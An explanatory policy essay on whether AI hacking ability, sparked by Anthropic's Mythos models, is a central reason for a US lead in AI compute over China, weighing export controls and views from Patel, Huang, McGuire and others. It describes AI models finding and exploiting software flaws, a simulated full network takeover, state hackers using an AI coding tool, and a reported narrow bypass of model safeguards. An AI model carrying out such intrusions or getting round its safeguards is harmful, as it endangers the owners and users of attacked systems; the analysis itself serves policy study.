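# Whether AI hacking ability is a central reason for a US lead in computing power

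## What a compute lead is and how AI hacking became a reason for one

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China to keep American companies ahead in compute. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to build and run AI models. Supporters have given military and economic reasons for the restrictions, and hacking was among their reasons early on. It became more prominent in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, by the company's account, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Some now treat AI hacking as a main reason for the United States to hold far more compute than China. Others reply that China already has enough compute, that hacking matters less than it seems, or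 that the lead is worth having for different reasons.

### Compute and the controls on it

Developers use compute to train AI models and to run them. During training, chips process huge quantities of text, code and practice tasks while adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Running the finished model is called inference, and the compute available for it limits how many copies can work at once and for how long. A country short of training compute may get a capable hacking model later than its rival. If it has the model but too little inference compute, it may be able to use the model against fewer targets or, when defending, to check less of its own software.

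A compute lead is one country's advantage over another in the amount and quality of AI compute it can use. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the House select committee on China that compute depends on how many chips a country has, how powerful they are and how well they work together (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026). Chip counts are therefore only a rough guide. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, and that the US lead in compute was larger than this threefold lead in chips.

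A lead in chips is also different from a lead in models. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and analysts usually measure a follower's lag as the number of months its models take to match what frontier models could already do. A follower can shorten its lag without buying any chips, for example through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it copies some of its abilities. If any developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, everyone with enough hardware to run it immediately catches up to that model's level.

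Export controls are the main legal tool for preserving the compute lead. They limit the sale or rental of advanced chips, chipmaking tools or models to foreign buyers. According to CNAS (2025), also a Washington think tank, the US has controlled exports of chipmaking equipment to China since 2019 and of AI chips since 2022, and it strengthened the chip rules in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped compute exports to most countries, but that rule has since been rescinded.

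*Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reduces the matter to how many chips China can buy and how many it can make. US policy on sales has loosened. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 processor to Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary testified the following April that none had yet gone to them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). Chips also reach China illegally. US prosecutors allege that one smuggling scheme, involving a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, yielded about $2.5 billion in sales from 2024 on. A Chinese company could also use chips in a data centre abroad, which is why Alperovitch asked for identity checks on cloud customers.

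The controls on chipmaking target the machines inside chip factories. China imported a record $51.1 billion of this equipment in 2025, by Alperovitch's figures, but the American share of those imports had fallen to 9 percent from 23 percent in 2016. The United States therefore needs its allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to restrict sales of their machines too. The MATCH Act, a proposed bill, would press them to do so. It would also apply the controls to all of China instead of named firms, and cover the servicing of machines already installed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

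### The stages of a cyberattack

A typical attack on a computer network runs through five stages.

1. The attacker finds a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. If no fix exists when someone first uses the flaw, it is a zero-day.
2. The attacker builds an exploit, the working code or input that turns the vulnerability into unauthorised access or control.
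3. The attacker gets in, either by running the exploit against a machine that faces the internet or by some humbler route such as a stolen password.
4. From that first machine the attacker moves through the network, gathering passwords and higher privileges along the way.
5. The attacker reaches the goal, which might be copying files, encrypting them for ransom or shutting equipment down.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own researchers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describe a 16-year-old flaw that the model found in FFmpeg, a widely used program for decoding video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each patch of the picture belongs to. It marks empty entries with the number 65,535. An attacker can build a frame with so many slices that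 one of them has that number, and the decoder then treats an empty entry as a real neighbour and writes data outside the memory set aside for it. The flaw lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes, and the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. In FreeBSD, an operating system, Mythos Preview both found a flaw and wrote an exploit for it, which gives a stranger with no password full control of a file server.

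Attackers often don't need zero-days. Once a developer publishes a fix, the flaw becomes public, and every machine without the fix remains vulnerable. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its installation on users' systems, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts it at weeks to months. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can also write exploits for these known flaws.

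By spring 2026 models had performed each of the five stages in at least one setting, but not the whole sequence against a well-defended target. The clearest recent advance was in building exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, found a large jump there. The evidence did not show how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws, because spending on the search had risen at the same time. Hackers had already used AI to get into real systems before Mythos. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool to target about 30 organisations, though only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, as Just Security recounts.

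The best evidence for the later stages comes from a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which researchers test attacks. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute gave the model access to the network at the start, and the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but declined to say whether it could beat good defences. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, in June 2026, and Epoch AI found it modestly better.

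### How Mythos entered the argument over chips

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partner organisations, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits to help these organisations find and fix flaws in their own code. It said that the model had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unfixed.

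The following month, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to both turn flaws into exploits and chain them into complete attacks. Anthropic engineers without security training had asked the model for a way into a system in the evening and found a working exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but feared the period before that. Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start before similar models became common.

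Anthropic said in the announcement that the model's hacking ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that it had not set out to train a hacking model. If that holds for other developers, any country that can train a strong general model will also get a strong hacking model, and export rules will have no separate weapons programme to target. A government that wants to delay another country's hacking ability therefore has to delay its general models, and compute is one of the few inputs it can restrict.

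Anthropic itself loosely connected the new capabilities to national rivalry, calling them "another reason" for the United States and its allies to stay well ahead in AI. The sentence does not mention chips, and "another reason" is a weaker claim than a central reason. Anthropic is also not neutral, since it has long supported export controls. Within days, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the link to chips explicit, citing Mythos to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a reason not to sell chips to China.

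Members of Congress soon took up the argument. In May, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to members of the House Homeland Security Committee in a closed briefing. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes one attendee as saying that members' interest in keeping the American advantage "basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power". In July, members of that committee and of the select committee on China took part in a war game about Beijing obtaining Mythos-level AI, according to the Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026).

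The hacking argument for a compute lead is older than Mythos, though Mythos gave it a concrete example. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire listed cyber risk among several motives for the original chip controls, along with autonomous weapons and economic advantage. A letter from senators opposing the H200 sales, which the Senate Banking Committee published in December 2025, warned that China wanted the chips for "military and cyber operations".

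### Three questions that people run together

Much of the debate since April slides between three different questions:

- Is AI hacking dangerous?
- Does an American compute lead reduce the danger?
- Is that reduction large enough to make hacking a central reason for the lead?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, is deeply alarmed about the danger but expects that efforts to contain the capability will fail, probably within months, because code leaks and rivals copy each other. Huang accepts that the United States should be ahead but denies that restricting chips would keep China from building such a model. ChinaTalk wants tighter controls and agrees that more compute makes for more dangerous hackers, but asks whether cyber is a "shiny object" that distracts from the rest of military power.

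Even if the danger is real, the best response may consist mostly of measures other than a compute lead. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* makes ten recommendations to the White House, most of them about securing American models, automating defence and sharing information. It mentions stronger export controls once, as an example of what the government might do if intelligence showed that a rival was close to a dangerous threshold.

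### Two tests of "central"

"Central" can mean at least two things, and each suggests a test.

The cost test is whether AI hacking alone would justify the controls despite their drawbacks. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites a New York Fed study from April 2024 that found significant domestic costs, and predicts that American makers of chipmaking equipment will suffer badly. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting China off pushes it to build its own chip industry, which would eventually weaken American leadership. China can also retaliate, as it did over rare earths, after which Washington shelved one extension of the controls. The only benefit the test counts against these drawbacks is preventing the harm from AI hacking that would happen if China had more compute but not if it had less.

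The difference test is whether the United States would choose different or looser controls if hacking dropped out of the reasoning. Some people would want the same controls. Alperovitch, testifying nine days after the Mythos announcement, asked the United States to grant no licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China, and he never mentioned AI hacking. He argued from economic and military competition and from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors with less and less human work. He said the country that gets there first may gain a lead that the other never closes. Anyone who holds that view already wants the strictest controls, so the hacking risk doesn't change which controls they support.

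In other cases, concern about AI hacking might affect which policy to choose. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, point out that current rules aim to keep China's chips a generation behind, and argue that the rules should aim to keep America's total compute ahead. If the concern is a very large number of AI hackers working at once, that supports limiting total compute, since enough older chips can also run many copies of an AI. Timing could matter too. For someone who wants a few extra months for patching, limits on chip sales, which can take effect soon, are more useful than limits on chipmaking tools, whose effect builds over years.

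AI hacking could also be a reason for controls that do not affect the compute lead. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, citing a security concern later described as a narrow way around the models' safeguards, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the department restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners two weeks later. The order was an export control on models and did not change how many chips either country had.

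The two tests can give different results. AI hacking might be serious enough to justify the controls by itself but have no effect on policy, because other reasons had already led to the same controls. It might also be too minor to justify the controls alone but still change a close decision, such as whether to license one more generation of chips.

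## The case for a compute lead as protection against AI hacking

The argument from AI hacking to a compute lead has four premises:

1. Frontier models are powerful hacking tools, and each generation hacks better than the last.
2. A country with more compute reaches each level of hacking ability before a country with less.
3. Whoever gets there first can find and repair the flaws in its own systems before a rival can attack them.
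4. More inference compute means more AI attackers working at once.

The conclusion is that a larger American lead over China means less danger to the United States from Chinese hacking.

Patel put most of this case to Nvidia's Jensen Huang in their April 2026 conversation. He said he did not know whether selling chips to China was a good idea and was playing devil's advocate, as he had when he took the opposite side with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His questions are a good statement of the case, but they are not evidence that he believes it.

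Patel argued that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but that American labs trained one first because they had more compute. Anthropic could therefore hold the model back for, say, a month while American companies patched their software. With more compute, a Chinese lab might have trained one first and deployed it widely. Patel added that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand, so the chips that run models matter as well as the chips that train them. Huang's main reply was that China already has enough compute for all of this.

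### Getting there first

The case for a compute lead depends on AI hacking ability continuing to rise, because the policy takes years to work. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a British government estimate that the cyber capabilities of frontier models now double every four months, down from every eight. At the new pace, a follower seven months behind has less than a third of the leader's ability (2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4), compared with a little over half at the old pace. A lead of the same length therefore gives an attacker a larger advantage when progress is faster. Defenders gain less from the faster pace because installing fixes still takes time.

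Compute might decide who comes first because, as Patel pointed out, AI labs in both countries say they are short of it. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told the podcast host Mallaby in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's national leaders all describe a shortage of compute. Huang had argued that chips matter less because China has many AI researchers. Patel thought the researchers made chip sales more worrying, since more compute would make all of them more productive.

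Patel claimed that "any marginal compute is helpful" to a country that wants a better model, not that China is harmless below some amount of compute. He grants that China can train a strong hacking model, so showing that it can doesn't refute him. His concern is when China will have one and how many copies it will have. But his argument doesn't show where restrictions should stop. If every extra chip adds some danger, the argument gives a little support to every restriction, and nobody can decide whether to sell a particular chip without knowing how much danger it adds.

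The argument also requires that China's progress depend on compute that the United States can withhold. In the Financial Times' *China’s own Mythos is coming*, McGuire argues that it does. Chinese companies train their models on American chips, copy American models through distillation, and make their own chips with American, Dutch and Japanese machines. Without these, he writes, Chinese models would trail by years, where they now trail by about seven months. He wants the United States to:

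- stop all exports of AI chips to China, including less advanced ones such as the H200;
- require export licences for large chip orders anywhere in the world, to cut off smuggling;
- stop Chinese companies from using controlled chips through cloud services;
- block China's access to American models, whether by export or remotely;
- stop exports of machines that can make advanced chips, including foreign machines that rely on American technology.

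McGuire writes that these steps could extend the lead to 18 months or more, but the article includes no calculation for that figure. Some of the extra months would come from blocking access to American models, which would make the models harder to copy but wouldn't limit compute, and a reader can't tell how many.

Later events partly supported McGuire's view that China depends on American technology. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which a joint American and British government assessment placed about six months behind American models in hacking. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire told Froman that, according to the White House, Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data distilled from American models. He concluded that China was becoming more reliant on American technology. If the White House is right, his conclusion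 seems fair, but a Chinese company also got the chips despite the controls.

McGuire's answer is to close the gaps, some of which are large. He told Schneider in *Emergency Pod* (2026) that the rules had for a time appeared to let the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy the most advanced chips without a licence. The Commerce Department issued guidance against this around the start of June. McGuire said nobody knows how many chips were sold this way, because sellers did not have to report them. So the United States may have more power to withhold compute than it has used. Past leaks don't prove that tighter controls would fail, but they do suggest that 18 months is a best case.

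CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* mentions suggestions that China may have had a comparable tool years before Anthropic did, and that the Chinese tool is easier to scale up and needs less human direction. CSIS presents this only as a possibility, but if it were true, China would have built its tool with less compute, which would seriously weaken the second premise.

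### Using the months for repair

McGuire writes in the Financial Times that China's seven-month lag is "the window to harden America's entire digital infrastructure" before Chinese hacking tools overtake American defences. He adds that the work is continuous because defenders must update their systems with each new model.

If Chinese models stay seven months behind American ones, then once a new American model can find a flaw, defenders have seven months to fix it before a Chinese model can find it too. A hospital that fixes the flaw in two months is safe from that Chinese model and would gain nothing from a longer lead, while one that never installs the fix will eventually be exposed however long the lead is. Extending the lead from seven months to 18 protects only the systems whose owners would take between seven and 18 months to find and fix the flaw. McGuire writes that every additional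 month means another bank, hospital or power grid secured. That is true if many systems fall in that range and someone is working on them.

Defenders also need the model itself, and they may get it late. IAPS notes that Mythos Preview was ready for internal use in late February, but Anthropic did not announce its programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, until 7 April. If the programme's partners received the model only then, about six weeks of the lead had already passed.

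Ben Buchanan helped design the chip controls as a White House adviser under President Biden. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said the best defence of the policy is that it gains time, and that a country that then fails to use the time gets "zero points". Buchanan, who disclosed that he advises Anthropic, was speaking in late 2025, before Mythos. He was cautiously optimistic about the long run, because if a machine could spot every insecure line of code, developers would run it before shipping, and attackers would have much less to work with. He expected a substantial transition period first, and on that view a lead is most useful during the transition.

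McGuire told Schneider that a big lead, combined with AI testing of every product before it ships, could almost reverse the attacker's advantage. He was more worried about biology, because physical defences take longer to deploy than software.

An article in War on the Rocks disputes that defenders can use a lead to get ahead. Anthropic expects others to match its model within six to 18 months, and the article calls even 18 months optimistic. It argues that even the most aggressive investment in defensive AI would not close the gap between attackers and defenders. If so, extra months would do little for defence, though limiting the number of Chinese attackers might still help.

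In a related objection, Mallaby suggested that how quickly a country puts AI to work may matter more than a lead of three to six months in the underlying model. McGuire replied that this depends on the size of the lead, and that no difference in speed could make up for one of 18 to 24 months. His reply is a reasonable defence of a very long lead, but it implies that a short lead could be worth little to a country that is slow to use AI.

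### How many attackers a country can run

A shortage of skilled people has long limited hacking. Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales* that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, and sees this as one reason cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. AI systems that carried out whole operations by themselves would remove that limit, and the next limit would be the compute to run them.

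This is the idea behind Patel's comparison of a million hackers with a thousand. His numbers are only an illustration. In the same conversation, he cited an estimate that China had about a tenth of American computing power, and no chip sale under discussion would multiply China's supply by a thousand. A million copies might also spend much of their time finding the same flaws.

IAPS describes more specifically how a state could use the extra compute. Governments have traditionally found or bought zero-days and used them against valuable targets. But somebody else may find and report a stockpiled flaw, or the target may not use the affected software. A state with plenty of compute could instead choose a target first, learn what software it runs, and then train and run specialised AI systems on that software until they found a way in. IAPS expects individual zero-days to lose value as more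 people find the same ones, so the main advantage would be the ability to produce new ones when needed.

IAPS presents this as something states could do. Defenders would then need to do more than repair the world's most popular programs, because attackers could also search for flaws in the obscure software that runs one particular power station. IAPS also cites tests in which ten times as much computation improved models' performance in simulated attacks by up to 59 percent, a gain far smaller than the increase in computation.

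Withers gives a reason to doubt that the United States could cancel out Chinese attackers by running more AI for defense. The most capable AI is becoming expensive to run, and defenders may be unable to afford it across all their systems, while attackers can concentrate on a few targets. If so, denying compute to China would be more useful than adding the same amount at home. But Beijing could give hacking priority on whatever chips it has, and a shortage would then hurt Chinese chatbot services and cloud customers long before it hurt Chinese hackers.

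### Three benefits with different requirements

People who support a compute lead because of AI hacking may want it to give the US time to strengthen its defenses, reduce Chinese attacks, or improve America's own ability to attack. All three benefits depend on frontier models being powerful hacking tools, but each also has its own requirements.

| Benefit | What else has to be true | What would increase it |
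|---|---|---|
| Time to defend | More compute gets the United States there first, and defenders use the months for repair | A longer lag between American and Chinese models |
| Fewer Chinese attacks | Inference compute limits Chinese hacking, and the United States can withhold it | Less compute available to Chinese hackers |
| American ability to attack | More compute gives the United States better or more numerous attackers, and its government can use them | Better models and more compute for American hackers |

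Building more data centres in America might lengthen China's lag if Chinese labs do not keep pace through distillation, but it would not change the number of Chinese attackers. Limits on inference compute, by contrast, could still help after China has a strong model. Kimi K3, for example, is an open-weight model, so nobody can take it back, but McGuire told Froman that it is too large for an ordinary computer and needs sophisticated chips, almost all of which come from American companies. He therefore wants export controls that forbid the use of American chips anywhere to run Chinese models.

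### The lead as a means of attack

McGuire's article and Patel's questions are mainly about protecting American systems, but some officials and contractors also openly want AI for attack. Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, called America's largely defensive posture "a losing strategy" and said the country "has to dominate the full spectrum of cyber operations", according to CyberScoop's *Pentagon cyber official calls advanced AI ‘revolutionary warfare’*. He saw models like Mythos as a great opportunity because American companies develop them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a "strategic imperative" to speed up AI for both offence and defence, though Booz Allen is a defence contractor with a commercial interest in that conclusion. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AI that finds flaws in adversaries' networks is a key part of national power, to the extent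 that hacking is.

The US government has already begun using AI for hacking. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, was using Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. The military's Cyber Command has appointed its first AI officer, whose job includes bringing AI into offensive and defensive operations, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

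A national lead does not automatically benefit these agencies. Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Buchanan draws a comparison with the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War but the Germans used to greater effect in the Second. Cyber Command's AI officer also told Axios that operators should be able to switch between models, including foreign ones. If a good foreign model is sufficient for some operations, the case for a lead as a means of attack is weaker.

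The United States must also choose between attack and defence when it discovers a flaw. If an American model finds one in a program that both countries use, the United States can report it, and the fix will protect Chinese users too. Or it can keep the flaw secret for an attack, which leaves its own hospitals and banks exposed. The months gained from a compute lead do not help repair the flaws it keeps. China faces the same choice. IAPS describes how China collects newly discovered flaws for the state, which either reports them to developers or keeps them for hacking.

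The founder of 360 Security Technology, a Chinese cybersecurity company, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could see the weaknesses in Chinese networks but the Chinese could not see those in American networks. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that his company presented its own system for finding flaws, Tulongfeng, and claimed that its AI had found more than 3,400 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had validated over 100. He had a product to promote, but his fear does not depend on American intentions, because a model that finds flaws so they can be repaired can also find them for an attack. If open talk of American dominance leads China to put more effort into such tools, it may shorten the lag that defenders rely on.

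### Whether a race rules out cooperation

Mallaby's strongest objection to the chip controls is that, by treating China as the enemy and denying it chips, the United States may have lost a partner that could have helped keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replied that Biden officials had considered this and did not expect Beijing to cooperate in good faith. He said China's leaders see arms control as a tactic the Americans used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. He also thought that managing the technology jointly with China would be much riskier than a large American lead. Mallaby had recently visited Chinese labs and academics, and found them more interested in AI safety than McGuire's account suggests.

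McGuire also argues that the United States can compete hard and still cooperate. His example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. During the Cold War, he writes in the Financial Times, the United States kept American technology out of the Soviet nuclear programme but eventually shared these locks. Both governments wanted to prevent theft and unauthorised launches. He proposes that the United States take the same approach to AI, maximising its lead while talking to Beijing about guardrails.

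He has since argued that a lead would make AI safer. While the race is close, he told Froman, American politicians will hesitate to slow their own companies with rules, and Chinese labs will cut corners because catching up looks possible. A long lead would give Washington room to regulate. But regulation that slows American companies also shortens the lead. If it delays the next American model by three months and Chinese labs do not slow down, American defenders get three months less warning the next time.

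The nuclear locks show that rivals can cooperate, but they are less help with Mallaby's worry about terrorists and rogue states. Each superpower could lock its own weapons without giving up any of them, and a lock did not help anyone build a bomb. China would have to give up more to keep strong hacking models away from criminals, because companies such as Moonshot publish their models for anyone to download and would have to stop once the models reached some level of ability. When Mallaby asked whether the United States should get serious about limiting powerful open models, McGuire agreed but said the first problem was staying ahead of China.

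## The case that China already has enough compute

Nvidia's Jensen Huang also wants the United States to stay ahead of China. "We should always be first and we should always have more," he told Patel when they discussed compute, and he agreed that it would be bad if a Chinese lab built the next Mythos before an American one. He wrote to the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America should get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country. But he doubts that withholding chips from China protects Americans from hackers, because he thinks China already has enough compute for dangerous hacking.

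### Why Huang thinks China has enough

Huang told Patel that Anthropic trained Mythos on a fairly mundane amount of "fairly mundane capacity", and that China has plenty of such capacity. He added that China makes 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips and has half of the world's AI researchers. Mainstream chips are mostly the ordinary kind that go into cars and appliances, so China's share of them is weak evidence about AI chips.

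Patel replied that export controls keep China from buying the machines needed for the newest chips. So its factories are stuck at 7 nanometres, a manufacturing generation that Nvidia moved on from years ago. Huang answered that a Chinese lab could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, because AI work can be split across them. That takes a lot of electricity, but he said China has so much that fully powered data centres stand empty. He also said that 7-nanometre chips are roughly as good as Hopper, the Nvidia generation on which labs trained most of today's models.

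Patel then brought up memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. It often limits both training and inference, and Patel thought the older memory available to China might be almost ten times slower than the newest, though he didn't have exact numbers. Huang replied that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is a networking company and can link many chips into one giant computer. When Patel said that Huawei's 910C chip had between a third and half the performance of Nvidia's H200, Huang said the Chinese simply use twice as many.

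Linking chips adds up their memory bandwidth as well as their calculating speed, so Huang's answer works if China has enough chips to link. But cheap electricity doesn't produce chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Huawei's total output of AI computing power is only a few percent of Nvidia's. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why China's powered data centres are empty if it has the chips to fill them. Huawei is trying to do what Huang describes. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company is building large clusters of chips and its own memory, but its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, won't be on sale until 2027.

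Huang also answered that better algorithms make up for weaker hardware. Chip manufacturing improves by about 25 percent a year, he said, while good computer science can make the same chip do ten times as much. He thinks Chinese researchers write especially clever algorithms because they are short of compute. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, replies that developing new algorithms itself takes compute. Better algorithms do reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level, such as that of Mythos, which supports Huang's case. But they don't close the gap with American labs, which can use the same methods on more chips.

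Huang concluded from this that China has "already reached that threshold and beyond". Patel asked why China would still want Nvidia's chips if it had enough compute. Huang said Nvidia's chips are better and easier to program, and that without them Chinese companies take the only choice they have. A more charitable reading is that China has enough compute for hacking but far too little for everything else it wants to do with AI. Chinese labs would then be right to complain of a shortage, but state hackers would not face one if they were given priority. This is more plausible for running a finished model than for training one, because training a frontier model is among a lab's largest uses of compute, and a general shortage is likely to delay it.

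### A threshold or a scale

Huang thinks that once a country has enough compute for dangerous hacking, more adds little danger, while Patel and Schneider think every addition matters. Schneider has doubts about how much hacking matters in war, but he sees no point at which armies would run out of uses for more compute. Demand for compute is soaring across industries because it raises productivity, and he expects the same in the military.

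Suppose China has the equivalent of a million H200s, and the United States is deciding whether to let Nvidia sell it another 100,000. (These are round numbers, not estimates.) If the danger depends on a threshold that China passed long ago, the shipment adds almost nothing to it, and the United States might as well allow the sale and earn the revenue. If the danger instead grows with compute, the shipment matters more, because it lets China run up to 10 percent more AI hackers at once. Alternatively, if one project could use every chip in the country, it could finish a ten-week training run about six days sooner. That is a small gain, but ten such shipments would double China's compute.

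Huang's case for selling chips to China depends on his claim that China is already past the threshold. If China were just short of it, the shipment that took it across would be the most dangerous sale the United States could make. Huang never told Patel where the threshold lies, and his only figure for Chinese production was that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips.

The idea of a compute threshold seems to fit training better than inference. A lab either has enough compute to train a model as good as Mythos in a reasonable time or it doesn't, but each extra chip lets it run more copies of the finished model. Even for training, the threshold probably changes over time. A Chinese model as good as Mythos would mostly find flaws that Mythos can also find, and American defenders have been using Mythos to repair those. To break into the repaired systems, an attacker would need a better model,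 which will usually take more compute or better algorithms.

The best evidence for Huang's view to emerge since April is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which trailed American models in hacking by only about six months. But the White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips. If so, K3 does not show that China could have built it with its own chips.

People also disagree about whether a shipment would increase China's total compute. Patel compared AI chips to enriched uranium, which he said the United States would not want to send abroad however many nuclear weapons it had. Huang called this a lousy analogy because China can make chips itself. If Huawei would replace every chip that Nvidia didn't sell, refusing to sell would not reduce China's compute. Mowshowitz argues that Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so Nvidia's chips would add to Huawei's. That seems right as long as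 Chinese buyers are short of chips, which by most accounts they are.

Patel argued that any extra compute helps China build a better model, and Huang asked him to acknowledge that any extra sale helps American industry. Both claims can be true, and neither man said how large these effects were. Huang also objected that Patel's logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips and even electricity. Patel answered that the United States already restricts the technology for making the most advanced memory.

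### What Huang would do instead

Huang would start with talks between American and Chinese AI researchers, and he wants both countries to agree on what AI must not be used for. Schneider calls it "willfully naïve" to expect this to solve the hacking problem. President Obama tried to agree on limits to hacking with Xi Jinping, and Schneider's offhand estimate is that the truce lasted "maybe three months". He adds that in recent years Chinese hackers have been caught inside American power grids, water utilities, ports and pipelines.

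Mowshowitz supports talks with China on AI safety but doubts this deal. He asks how anyone would check that China was keeping its promise not to use an ability it had. He thinks someone would at least have to restrict and monitor what users ask the models to do, and that it is easier to agree not to develop the ability. But neither government has proposed to stop building models that are good at coding, and Anthropic says hacking ability comes with coding ability.

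Huang's second proposal is a healthy open-source security industry. He imagines one very capable AI agent surrounded by thousands of others that keep it safe and secure. He argues that start-ups and researchers need open models to build such systems, and that many of those models come from China, so the United States shouldn't stifle that work. Open models let defenders outside programmes like Project Glasswing examine and adapt a strong model, but they are equally available to attackers. Mowshowitz points out that even if Beijing kept a promise not to hack, North Korea could download the same Chinese models.

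Third, Huang wants Chinese developers to keep working on American chips and on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them. He fears that Chinese open models will otherwise run best on Huawei's chips, and that countries in Asia, Africa and the Middle East will then buy Huawei's chips to run them. Patel asked how building models on American chips would prevent a cyberattack. "There's no guarantee either way," Huang said. His proposal is mainly about who wins the world market for chips. That may be a good reason to sell to China, but the proposal offers little protection against hacking.

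Selling American chips to China could help indirectly if China's dependence on them gave Washington leverage over Beijing. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, says opponents of tighter controls are betting on this. But to use that leverage, Washington would have to threaten to stop sales, and Beijing has good reason to avoid becoming dependent. It already limits purchases of American chips. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s for which it held American licences.

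### Whether controls speed up China's self-reliance

Huang objects more broadly that controls help China's chip industry by removing its best competitor. He told Patel that the controls had already accelerated that industry and forced Chinese AI developers to focus on domestic chips. In remarks prepared for House members on 1 December 2026, he argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market to grow in, and compared this to America's loss of leadership in 5G mobile networks.

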